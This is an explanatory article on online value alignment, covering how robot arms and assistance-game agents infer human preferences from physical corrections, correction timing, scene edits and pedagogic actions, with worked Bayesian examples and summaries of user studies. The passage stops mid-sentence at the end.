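# Online value alignment: how robots learn human values during interaction

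## What it means for a robot to learn values during a task

Online value alignment is the branch of robotics concerned with robots that estimate what a person wants while working with them, and change their behaviour before the task is over. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical example, in which a robot arm carries a mug of coffee from the top of a cabinet down to a table while its owner sits nearby. The arm will reach the table, but it is holding the mug high enough that the mug may break if it slips, so the owner reaches over and pushes the arm down.

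When an owner pushes a robot arm to make it carry a mug lower over a table, most arms that work near people treat the push as a disturbance. The common method, impedance control, makes the arm act like a spring fixed to its planned path, so it yields to the hand and returns to the path when the hand lets go. The owner then has to push again. Losey and colleagues instead treat the push as deliberate. On their reading, the owner pushed because the plan was wrong, which means the objective that produced it was wrong too. A robot that corrects the objective can keep the mug low for the rest of the trip without further help, including over a second table where nobody has pushed it down.

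### Features, weights and beliefs

For this to work, the robot needs some way to represent what the owner might want. A feature is a measurable property of behaviour, such as the height of the mug above the table. Researchers write φ for the features at one moment and Φ for their sum over a whole trajectory, the path from start to goal. The value weights, θ, are numbers that say how much the person cares about each feature. Multiplying weights by features and adding up gives a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour. For a trajectory ξ:

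$$R(\xi;\theta) = \theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

Suppose the arm can take two routes, each scored on total height and path length, both scaled from 0 to 1. The direct route has height 0.8 and length 0.1, and the low route has height 0.2 and length 0.4. Both weights are negative because the owner wants less of each. With weights of −0.2 on height and −0.8 on length, the direct route scores −0.24 and the low route −0.36, so the arm takes the direct route. If the weights change to −0.6 and −0.4, the scores become −0.52 and −0.28, so the arm takes the low route. In most of this literature, "learning values" means finding these weights.

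Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. Usually, many reward functions would explain the same behaviour. For example, an owner who pushes the robot's arm down may care about the height of the mug, or may just want the arm out of the way of the television. A careful robot therefore keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each set of value weights it considers possible.

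People also act imperfectly, and a model that allowed for no mistakes would break at the first clumsy push. The standard remedy is the noisy-choice (or Boltzmann) model, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, set out in general form. A person with value weights θ picks option c from a set of options C with probability

$$P(c \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta R(c;\theta)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta R(c';\theta)}}$$

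The person is more likely to choose better options but can still choose worse ones. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably they choose the better option. When β is zero, they choose at random, and when β is large, they almost always choose the best option.

### The learning loop

Online systems differ in a great many details but run much the same cycle:

1. The robot acts on its current estimate of the value weights, or proposes an action and waits.
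2. The person gives a signal: a push, a yes or no, a choice between two options, a sentence. Sometimes the signal is that the person does nothing.
3. The robot interprets the signal by working out which value weights would have made it likely.
4. It updates its estimate.
5. It replans with the new estimate straight away, and the cycle starts again.

The coffee arm repeats this loop at every time step of its control program, but the weights don't change in a step without a push.

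Most of the difficulty lies in interpreting what the person does. To interpret an action, Jeon and colleagues consider what else the person could have done and what each option would have meant for the robot's behaviour. For example, a person can press an off switch or leave it alone. Leaving it alone corresponds to the trajectory the robot was about to execute, while pressing it corresponds to the same trajectory up to that moment, followed by standing still. Somebody who presses the switch therefore prefers the trajectory that stops. The same method covers pushes, comparisons and spoken instructions. The paper acknowledges that the robot rarely observes the person's set of options, and that the inference may suffer if the designer guesses that set wrongly.

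Even with the right options, one signal can have several explanations. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a person dragging a robot arm away from a laptop. The drag also moves the arm away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. A learner can therefore fit the correction perfectly and still attribute it to the wrong feature.

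### One update, worked by hand

Suppose the robot considers only two hypotheses about its owner. Under hypothesis A the owner wants the mug low, and pushing has a reward of 2 while not pushing has a reward of 0. Under hypothesis B the owner is content with the height, so pushing is worth 0 and not pushing is worth 1. The robot starts with a belief of 0.5 in each, and β = 1. The noisy-choice model then gives the probability of a push under each hypothesis:

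| Hypothesis | Reward: push | Reward: no push | Probability of a push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wants the mug low | 2 | 0 | e² / (e² + 1) = 0.881 |
| B: content with the height | 0 | 1 | 1 / (1 + e) = 0.269 |

The owner pushes. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting belief by the probability of what happened, then rescales so that the two add to 1:

$$P(A \mid \text{push}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.881}{0.5 \times 0.881 + 0.5 \times 0.269} \approx 0.77$$

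If the owner pushes again, the robot starts from a belief of 0.77 instead of 0.5, and the same calculation raises it to about 0.91. The robot can then plan for the average of the two hypotheses, weighted by belief, or for the more likely one.

How far the 0.91 can be trusted depends heavily on β, which someone had to choose. With β = 0 the belief would never leave 0.5, and with β = 5 a single push would take it to 0.99. The calculation also counts the two pushes as separate pieces of evidence, a convenient assumption that Losey and colleagues make for their arm too. If the second push only finishes what the first began, the robot ends up more confident than it should be.

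In this small model, a moment without a push is also evidence, and it lowers the belief in A from 0.5 to 0.14. A robot that applied the rule every tenth of a second would nearly rule out A before the owner had raised a hand. The coffee arm avoids this problem by learning only from pushes, but that discards whatever their timing might reveal, which may be a real loss. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) trained a model on 876 corrections from 120 people who had supervised a robot arm. They assumed that a person's valuation of the robot's behaviour falls steadily until the person steps in. The model predicted the time left before an intervention with an average error of about a second. Shuffling the order of the learned values made the predictions worse, so the trend itself carried information. Wang and Fitzgerald tested this on recorded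 corrections and have not yet used the learned values to steer a robot while someone corrects it.

### Stored data and live data

The older and still more common way to do IRL is offline. Engineers collect demonstrations, fit a reward function to all of them and deploy the result. Offline learning suits the usual training procedure, which *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) describes as two nested loops. The inner loop finds good behaviour for a guessed reward function, the outer loop adjusts the guess, and both need long trajectories and large batches of data to converge.

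*Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration* (2017) made an early argument for learning online. It points out that an offline learner has to store every past observation and refit to all of them whenever it needs an answer, and that the person's preferences may have changed in the meantime. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compared an incremental learner with a batch one on a task where a robot has to get past patrols it can only partly see. The incremental method learned about as well in much less time, so it timed out on fewer attempts and the robot got through more often.

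For a robot in somebody's home, the main advantage of learning during a task is that it can adapt to the person it works for. People want different things, and Losey and colleagues note that the same person's objective can change from task to task and even from day to day. A dataset of other people's coffee deliveries gives the robot a sensible starting point, but the robot can't learn from it how high its owner wants the mug this morning. It might learn that from a single push by the owner.

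A robot that learns values during a task has very little data and very little time. *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Zhu, 2024) studies a learner that has only a single unfinished trajectory to learn from. The method has to complete each update before the next movement arrives, so it takes one quick step towards a better estimate instead of solving the problem fully. Because one trajectory is so little evidence, the method also adds a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from a prior, a starting guess trained on related tasks. A learner that compared only the movements so far would treat the latest one as the last, so the method fills in the rest of the trajectory with predicted behaviour before comparing anything. These choices let the robot produce an estimate quickly, but early on that estimate depends a good deal on the prior.

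The coffee arm also relies on approximations. Ideally, a robot would plan every move while allowing for everything it might still learn about its owner, but computing this exactly takes far too long for an arm that must respond within milliseconds or seconds. Losey and colleagues therefore have the robot keep a single best guess of the value weights instead of a full probability distribution over them, and replan one trajectory at a time. The robot also plans as if its uncertainty were about to vanish, so it never tries something just to find out what the owner thinks of it.

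In simulation, these shortcuts reduced performance only slightly. Regret, the reward lost by acting on the estimate instead of the person's true values, was 0.62 for the fast method and 0.55 for a slower method that kept a full belief. This is encouraging, but the test had one unknown weight, and the slower method considered only two possible values for it. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much reward would be lost on a real arm with a dozen features.

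### Within a movement, between rounds, between sessions

"During the task" can mean several things, and the time available for learning varies enormously between them.

The coffee arm learns within one movement. Liu and Zhu's method does too, but its learner only watches. In one of their motivating cases, rescuers must infer a gunman's intentions from his movements so far, before he finds the people in hiding.

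Other systems learn between rounds of a task, when the robot can stop and ask. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which three robot scouts cross an unknown map on behalf of a human commander. Each scout proposes a move, the commander accepts or rejects it, and the scouts revise their estimate of the commander's values before they act. The scouts may propose only once per round. Otherwise they could keep proposing moves until the commander agreed, and the commander would in effect be controlling them remotely.

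Learning between sessions takes place over days or weeks. The robot mostly stores facts and stated preferences, often as text, and has no weights to adjust. *CarryOn* (2026) reports on a sandwich-making robot arm that remembers users' requests from earlier conversations. When users revised their preferences, it followed the new ones in 20 of 24 subtasks. Designers must also decide what the robot should forget. In *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026), a resident's laptop is moved from its usual backpack while the resident is ill, then returned after recovery. A robot that overwrites its old notes during the illness loses information it needs a week later, and in the experiments it helped to keep past sightings available. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) found that memory also helped language-model agents, which have no bodies, follow a user's preferences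 across sessions. More contact provides more data, but *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) observes that the user and the household keep changing while the robot tries to build a reliable picture of them.

Learning is "online" in the strict sense only if a changed estimate of the value weights alters what the robot does next in the same task. Learning within a movement or between rounds meets this definition, but memory between sessions mainly gives the robot a better starting point.

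### What counts as a value

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found authors using "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. They suggest distinguishing the three terms. Values are the most general and abstract, goals are what values become in a particular situation, and preferences are priorities between options. By these definitions, the coffee arm learns a preference about the height of the mug, and the scouts learn how their commander ranks four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. Yuan and colleagues call that ranking the commander's values and write it as four percentages that add up to 100.

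*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) does aim at the more abstract level, and splits the problem in two. A value's grounding is what it means in a given setting, expressed as a way to measure it. A person's value system is how that person weighs the grounded values against each other. In the paper's example, a driver cares about efficiency, grounded as travel time, and sustainability, grounded as fuel use. A short route through the city scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, while a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. If the driver gives efficiency twice the weight, the totals are −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the motorway, so the motorway is the better choice even though it scores worse on efficiency.

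The weights in this example have meaning only relative to the units. If time is measured in units half as long, the efficiency scores double, and the totals become −9.2 for the city and −9.6 for the motorway. The same two-to-one weighting now leads to the other route. The instruction "Efficiency matters twice as much to me" is therefore incomplete until someone has fixed the grounding. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn both the grounding and the weights from data, though so far only in simulation, and they assume that everyone involved shares roughly the same grounding.

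Most online systems rely on the designer to ground values in features chosen in advance. A robot with such a system can learn from a few pushes that its owner puts safety ahead of speed. But it can learn whether safety means carrying a mug low, moving its arm slowly or keeping well away from the laptop only if the designer has supplied a feature for each. Other values are harder to turn into features. There is no obvious way, for example, to measure equity from the position of an arm. *RobotValues* (2026), a set of test scenarios for household robots facing conflicts between human values, includes equity, privacy and the user's welfare, and draws its labels from how the people affected react in each scenario instead of from a fixed list.

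## Learning from physical corrections

When its owner pushes the coffee arm, the arm senses the push as torques on its joints. Before its next movement, it has to infer from those torques how much its owner cares about the height of the mug. Losey and colleagues start with the ideal method for making this inference, then simplify it until an arm can run it in real time.

### The full problem

They model the situation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard mathematical description of a decision-maker who cannot see everything that matters. The arm can measure the positions and velocities of its joints, but not the value weights θ, which only the owner knows. At each moment, the arm chooses its motor torques and observes any torques the owner adds. The noisy-choice model connects these observations to θ by assuming that the owner is more likely to apply a push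 that leads to a high total reward, under θ, from then on. The reward includes a penalty for the owner's effort, so the arm can't score well by letting the owner drag it through the task.

A robot that solved this problem would respond optimally to pushes. It could anticipate them, or move partly to see whether the owner objects. But a solution has to specify an action for every combination of arm position, velocity and belief about θ. An arm with seven joints has seven positions and seven velocities, and three features add three hidden weights, for a total of seventeen continuous dimensions. An arm can't take much longer than a second to respond to a push, and Losey and colleagues point out that recent solvers could not finish a toy problem with four dimensions within a second.

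### Three approximations

The first step in making the problem manageable is to separate estimation from planning. The robot plans as though its uncertainty were about to vanish, so it only has to estimate θ from the pushes so far and find the best movement for that estimate. It also never counts on the owner to move it, which suits an owner who would rather leave it alone.

They also replace the belief over θ with a single estimate, the value weights that are most probable given the pushes so far and the robot's starting guess.

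Finally, the robot plans a single trajectory from start to goal instead of computing the full solution, a policy that gives an action for every situation the arm might be in. An impedance controller keeps the arm near this trajectory. After each update, the robot replans from the original start, even though part of that path already lies behind it. If it replanned from wherever the owner had just pushed it, the planned position would always match the actual one, so the arm would never pull back and the owner couldn't feel where it planned to go.

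### From a force to an intended trajectory

Working with trajectories also makes a push easier to interpret. Under the original model, the robot would have to calculate, for each candidate θ, how well the rest of the task would go after each possible push. Instead, it estimates the path that the owner would have preferred:

$$\xi_h = \xi_r + \mu A^{-1} U_h$$

Here ξ_r is the robot's planned trajectory and ξ_h is the owner's intended one. U_h contains the force at the current moment and zeros for every other moment, and μ sets how far a given force bends the trajectory. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the bend over neighbouring points.

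Suppose the path has five points, the first and last are fixed, and the owner pushes the middle one down by 10 centimetres. A simple choice of A penalises differences in displacement between neighbouring points, so the points drop by 0, 5, 10, 5 and 0 centimetres. If A did not link neighbouring points, only the middle one would move, and the "intended" path would contain a spike the owner did not want.

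*Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2017) introduced the idea, using it to change a robot's path directly, without any learning. The method bends only a stretch of the path ahead of the robot. It assumes the person will keep pushing with the same force, and finds a smooth shape that rejoins the old path without a jolt. The push changes the path more when μ is large and very little when μ is near zero.

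When a person pushes a robot arm onto a different path, learning from that path works better than only following it. Losey and colleagues simulated a user who wanted an arm to keep a cup away from a laptop. An arm that learned from the corrections followed the desired path by itself after four of them. An arm that only adjusted its path needed more corrections and more effort from the user, because each push changed only the nearby part of the path.

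### Deriving the update

The robot now has two paths to compare. With β set to 1, the noisy-choice model gives the probability that an owner with weights θ would intend ξ_h:

$$P(\xi_h \mid \xi_r;\theta) \propto e^{R(\xi_h;\theta) - \lambda\lVert \xi_h - \xi_r\rVert^2}$$

The term with λ stands for effort, which grows as the owner bends the path further. To turn this expression into an exact probability, the robot would have to add it up over every path the owner could have intended, which again takes too long. Laplace's method approximates such a sum from its behaviour around a single point, in this case the robot's own path. Written as a logarithm, the result is

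$$\ln P(\xi_h \mid \xi_r;\theta) \approx \theta \cdot \left(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\right) - \lambda\lVert \xi_h - \xi_r\rVert^2$$

A set of weights therefore explains the push well if it makes the intended path score much higher than the planned one. Larger weights can always widen that gap, so something has to hold them back. The prior does this. It is a bell curve centred on the starting estimate θ₀, with variance α. Once the robot adds up all the pushes, includes the logarithm of the prior and drops the terms without θ, its best estimate is the θ that maximises

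$$\sum_{\tau} \theta \cdot \left(\Phi(\xi_h^{\tau}) - \Phi(\xi_r^{\tau})\right) - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives θ₀ plus α times the sum of the feature differences. Each new push adds one term to that sum, so the robot doesn't need to store the old pushes. It can apply

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\left(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\right)$$

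The robot raises a feature's weight if the feature is higher along the intended path than along the planned one, and lowers the weight if the feature is lower. Here α, the variance of the prior, acts as the learning rate, so a robot that starts out confident in its weights changes them only slightly with each correction. The same rule already existed in coactive learning, along with a proof about its regret.

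A single α scales the updates for every feature equally, and the robot keeps no record of which weights it has good evidence for. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, describe an owner who pushes a coffee-carrying arm away from a laptop when a table is nearby. The arm learns to avoid both, even if the owner wouldn't mind it crossing the table. They replace α with a Kalman gain, a matrix that sets the size of each step from the robot's current uncertainty. The robot also updates that uncertainty after every correction, so its uncertainty can be low for the laptop and high for the table. While the owner is still there to help, the robot can choose a starting position that makes a correction about the table more likely. Once the owner has gone, it can avoid the table as a precaution. In simulations with 48 arrangements of start, laptop and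 table, this robot learned faster than one using a single α, even though the simulated user's corrections violated the Kalman filter's assumptions about noise. These experiments involved no real people.

Pushing a robot too hard can also make its behavior unstable. *StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) describes an arm that alternates between avoiding and approaching a pitcher because its user over-corrects it. To stabilize the arm, the paper adds a learned correction term to the learning update.

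### Unintended learning

A person who pushes down on a seven-joint arm rarely changes only the height of the cup it holds. The cup may also tilt or move closer to the person's body. The update can't separate the intended part of the push from the accidental part, so the robot learns from both. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning, and the person has to make further pushes to undo it.

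To fix this, they assume that each push is about one feature. Ideally, the robot would predict how its path's features would change if it adjusted one weight at a time, and pick the weight whose prediction best matched the push. Computing this takes too long, so they assume that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature. The robot then updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. Which feature changed most depends on how the features are scaled, so they normalise them first. At the next time step, the person can correct something else.

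Suppose the two features are closeness to the table and distance from the owner. Both weights start at zero, and α = 0.5. The owner pulls the cup down and accidentally brings it a little nearer, which changes the features by (0.4, −0.1). The full update gives

$$\theta = (0,0) + 0.5 \times (0.4, -0.1) = (0.2, -0.05)$$

The arm has learned to carry the cup lower, but also to slightly prefer being near its owner. The restricted rule gives (0.2, 0) and avoids the second change.

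In a simulation of this kind of mistake, the user wanted the cup closer to the table but tended to pull it towards their own body as well. The user corrected the arm at an average of 5.24 time steps under the full update and 3.56 under the restricted one. When the simulated user corrected perfectly, the two rules produced the same behaviour.

### Two studies with people

For the first user study, Losey and colleagues recruited ten people, all with technical backgrounds, to work with a seven-joint arm carrying a cup. The arm tilted the cup in one task, carried it too high in another and took it over a laptop in a third. Each person did every task twice with a learning arm and twice with an ordinary impedance-controlled arm. With the learning arm, people used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm stayed closer to the desired behaviour. Participants also rated both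 arms on seven-point scales, where higher is better:

| What participants rated | Impedance arm | Learning arm |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Collaborated with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Response was not surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 |

The last two rows concern predictability, and neither difference is statistically significant. One participant said that after a hard enough push the arm "would seem to fall into another mode". An impedance-controlled arm, by contrast, always returns to the same path.

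The gap in understanding is large, but the impedance arm couldn't learn, so its low score is not surprising. Each task had only one unknown weight, and the researchers chose the "true" weights and showed participants the path to aim for. People could evidently steer the arm towards a known target by pushing it, but the study did not test whether their pushes would reveal their own preferences.

Twelve people took part in the second study, which compared the two update rules. The arm's plans now depended on three features: path length, height above the table and the tilt of the cup. When the height and tilt weights both started out wrong, the restricted rule ended with weights closer to the target than the full update did. When only the height weight was wrong, the restricted rule protected the tilt weight, which was already correct, but its final plan was further from the correct height above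 the table than the full update's.

This is a little awkward, because the simulation in which the restricted rule did better also had only one wrong weight. One possible explanation is that some pushes meant to lower the cup tilted it more than they lowered it. The restricted rule would then have adjusted only the weight for tilt, while the full update would have adjusted the weights for both tilt and height.

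In both tasks, the restricted rule led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo their corrections. But they did not push with significantly less force or for significantly less time, and the regret of the path the arm actually followed did not differ significantly overall. Which rule is better seems to depend on how many of the robot's weights are wrong at the start, and the robot doesn't have that information. Both studies gave the arm every feature it needed. If a person pushes for a reason that none of the features captures, the robot will attribute the push to a feature it does have under either rule.

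### Pushes that make sense only together

The update treats each push as separate evidence. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, show how this can go wrong when two robot arms carry a bag of groceries towards a wet part of a table. The person wants to move the bag to the dry side without squeezing or stretching it, but can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves one arm towards the dry side and distorts the bag. The second push moves the other arm and restores the bag's shape. A robot that learns from the first push alone will infer that the person doesn't mind a distorted bag.

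Their method scores the whole sequence of K pushes. For each candidate set of weights, the robot calculates the "accumulated evidence":

$$D(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \delta^{K-i} R(\xi_i;\theta) - \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert a_i \rVert^2$$

Here a_i is the i-th push and ξ_i is the path after that push. The number δ makes earlier paths count for less, and γ sets the cost of effort. The robot then compares this score with D*(θ), the highest score that any sequence of K pushes could have reached under the same weights:

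$$P(\text{pushes} \mid \theta) \approx e^{D(\theta) - D^*(\theta)}$$

If the person cares about the bag, even the best possible sequence of pushes distorts it briefly, so the actual pushes score close to the best. If the person doesn't care, the push that restored the bag's shape was wasted effort, so the actual pushes fall short of the best score. The comparison therefore favours the weights that explain both pushes.

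Finding the best sequence of pushes is slow because it means choosing both when to push and how. The robot does this before the task, trying random timings and optimising the pushes for each. During the task, it only has to score the pushes the person makes.

Nine people tested the method on two real arms, and each person gave five rounds of corrections. The robot had to choose the right weights from three candidates. It succeeded 82.22% of the time when it used the sequence of pushes, 53.33% when it used only the final path, and 31.11% when it treated the pushes as independent. Random guessing would succeed about 33% of the time, so treating the pushes as independent was no better than chance.

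Li and colleagues chose a task in which no single push could be right, so the sequence of corrections should matter most there. They also ran a browser-based test with 15 people. With one simulated robot, the final path was about as informative as the sequence, because users could correct that robot almost completely. With two robots, the final path was much less informative than the sequence. Learning from the sequence would probably help less with the coffee arm, where one push may be enough. The preparation also limits the robot to sets of weights that it has examined in advance.

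### When people step in

The timing of a person's correction can also be informative. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used data from 120 people who had each supervised 64 attempts by a robot arm to put a block in a matching hole. The participants believed the arm was learning from them, but it was following prepared paths. They made 3,585 corrections.

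The researchers trained one model to predict when a person would correct the robot, given a possible goal. A second model estimated the goal from where the person grasped the gripper and how they first moved it. Together, the models located the goal better than either did alone, provided that the corrections came within the first 90% of the planned movement. When the data included later corrections, adding timing made the estimate worse than using position and movement alone. Timing also didn't help once the person had let go, because people usually released the gripper very close to the goal. Timing is therefore most useful for an early guess, while the person is still moving the arm.

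The same data suggest that people step in for reasons besides an inefficient path. A model based on efficiency alone predicted interventions less well than one that also included the arm's direction, the smoothness of its motion and how clearly that motion revealed its goal.

Wang and Fitzgerald's later study, which assumed that a person's valuation falls until they step in, used corrections from this dataset. The researchers turned each correction into a set of comparisons. They counted each moment before the intervention as better than the one that followed. For the period after it, they matched 30 points on the corrected path with 30 on the path the robot had planned, and counted each corrected point as better than its match. They also tried assuming that the person's valuation rises to a peak before it drops, but this gave worse results.

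The comparisons from after the intervention were better for finding the goal. Their KL divergence, which is zero when the estimated probabilities match the target exactly, was 0.073, compared with 0.159 for those from before the intervention. The earlier comparisons were better for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 for the later ones. A model that combined both kinds did well on both tasks, including with people who were not in its training data.

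These results all come from neural networks. With a weighted sum of features instead, like the one the coffee arm uses, the divergence rose from 0.073 to 1.574, a far larger difference than the one between the two kinds of comparison. A weighted sum may be too simple to capture how people judge a movement, at least with the motion features used here. Because the arm never actually learned, the data also can't show how people would time their corrections once a robot began to respond.

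### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Some preferences are hard to express by moving a robot. For example, pushing the arm doesn't show that a cup on the table should be further from a laptop. Ngui and colleagues therefore let the person change the scene instead. In extended reality, a virtual arm repeats the same path while the person moves virtual objects until the path becomes acceptable. The arm's speed, posture and path length stay the same, so the edit can only reflect a preference about the object that moved.

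The researchers tested this in simulation, generating the corrections themselves and training each model with five random seeds. In one scenario, a cup stood beside a laptop, and the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. None of the models could distinguish the two objects when trained on corrections to the arm. When trained on edits that moved the laptop, a model that used hand-built descriptions of each object's position relative to the gripper learned roughly the right area to avoid. Graph neural networks, which had to learn such relationships, marked too wide an area.

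The graph networks did better in another scenario, where the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. This time the corrections were to the arm, with extra examples showing that the robot didn't need to avoid the laptop when the cup was closed. The graph networks learned this exception with almost no error, while an earlier method that had no information about the cup's state treated open and closed cups alike.

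So far, such edits teach the robot a new feature, such as closeness to the laptop, but not how much weight to give it. Ngui and colleagues suggest that people could reveal the weight by stopping an edit as soon as the path becomes acceptable. They have not yet run a user study, so nobody knows how often people would move the laptop instead of the arm.

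## When the person teaches and the robot knows it

The coffee arm assumes that its owner pushes only to get a better path. An owner who knows that the arm is learning may also push to teach it, for example by forcing the mug lower than necessary to make the correction obvious. If the arm took that push to show the height the owner wants, it would carry the mug too low. To avoid this, the robot needs a model of a person who acts knowing that the robot learns from what they do.

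### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed such a model, known as CIRL or an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and see each other's actions. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state of the world s, the person's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and the value weights θ. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ, and the person knows those probabilities.

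The robot shares the person's reward without copying the person's desires. If the person wants coffee, the robot earns reward when the person gets coffee, not when it gets a cup for itself. The person benefits when the robot is better informed, which gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. Nobody has to program teaching or learning as a separate goal.

In the paper's example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person first makes two items. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

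Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the person, and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person working alone would make two staples. A robot that expects people to act as if alone would infer that θ is below 0.5, take the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person had made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50. The person would lose 0.02 on their own items and gain 4.1 on the robot's. With this robot, the person does better by making one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, while a person working alone would choose one of each only at exactly 0.5.

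Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a teacher who steers a robot around a grid before the robot continues by itself. In one case, a teacher who maximised reward went straight to the best area and stayed there, while one who chose an instructive route visited both good areas. Over 500 random sets of value weights, instructive routes left the robot with less regret. Regret was lowest when the robot expected a moderately noisy teacher. If the robot expects random behaviour, it learns nothing from the route, and if it expects perfect behaviour, it can't distinguish between the many sets of weights that predict the same route.

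### Planning over the robot's belief

When two players know different things, each may have to reason about everything the other has seen, which makes planning extremely slow. An assistance game is easier because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "add tomatoes if you want soup, and bread if you want a sandwich". The coordinator's problem is a POMDP, like the coffee arm's. They prove that the robot can act optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ, without remembering how it arrived at that belief.

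The difficulty is the number of possible rules. A rule names one action for every θ, so the coordinator has

$$|A_H|^{|\Theta|} \times |A_R|$$

options at each step. Here |A_H| and |A_R| are the numbers of actions open to the person and the robot, and |Θ| is the number of possible values of θ. With three actions each and six possible recipes, that makes 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 options.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid searching through the rules. Their algorithm plans backwards from the end of the task, so at each step it already has the robot's planned response to anything the person might do. Since the person knows θ, the algorithm can calculate what each of the person's actions is worth:

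$$Q_H(s,a_H)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V_{a_H}(s')\right]$$

In this formula, s includes θ, and V is the value of continuing from the next state s′ with the part of the robot's plan that follows a_H. 𝔼 is the average over possible next states, each weighted by its probability given both actions. The algorithm keeps only the person's best action for each θ. In the example, that leaves three options instead of 2,187, and Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting plan is still optimal. The algorithm can also use the noisy-choice model instead of the person's best action, so the person doesn't have to be perfectly rational.

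With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and theirs took 0.11. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while theirs solved six in 0.31 seconds. These problems were still small. *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that most earlier work on assistance games used about ten or fewer possible reward parameters. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, that no efficient algorithm for a repeated version of the game can guarantee more than about 63% of the best achievable reward in the long run.

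### Why this ingredient and not the other?

Suppose a person and a robot each add one ingredient to a meal, and the person goes first. A sandwich still needs two portions of bread, while soup needs one of bread and one of tomatoes, so bread fits both dishes but tomatoes fit only soup.

A person who wants a sandwich will add bread. A person who wants soup and isn't thinking about the robot has no reason to prefer either ingredient, so suppose they pick at random. If the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 in each dish and sees the person add bread, Bayes' rule gives

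$$P(\text{sandwich} \mid \text{bread}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.67$$

A person who wants soup and is thinking about what the robot will learn will choose tomatoes, because tomatoes rule out the sandwich. Choosing an action partly for what it will teach is called pedagogic behaviour. If the robot expects this, choosing bread becomes stronger evidence that the person wants a sandwich, since someone who wanted soup would probably have avoided bread. This reasoning is called pragmatic inference. If people who want soup choose tomatoes 90% of the time, seeing the person choose bread raises the robot's belief that they want a sandwich to 0.91, or to 1 if people who want soup always choose tomatoes.

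Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, extended this reasoning to tasks with several steps. Their person follows the noisy-choice model, and their robot updates its belief b_R to match:

$$\pi_H(a_H \mid s,b_R,a_R;\theta) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,b_R,a_H,a_R;\theta)}$$

$$b_R'(\theta) \propto \pi_H(a_H \mid s,b_R,a_R;\theta)\, b_R(\theta)$$

Q is the total reward the team can expect from this point on. It depends on the robot's belief because a better-informed robot will be more helpful later. This makes the problem circular, since the person's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on how the person chooses. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the last step to look for a way of acting and a way of interpreting that are consistent with each other.

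The method was tested on a simulated cooking task called ChefWorld. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toasted bread, while salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toasted bread. Only the robot can purée or toast. In one example, the person wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad. On the second turn, the person waits. A literal robot, which assumes that people act without trying to teach, fails to work out what the person wants. A pragmatic robot sees the same actions, reasons that a person who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and helps make soup.

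With four possible recipes, the simulated teams made the right dish this often:

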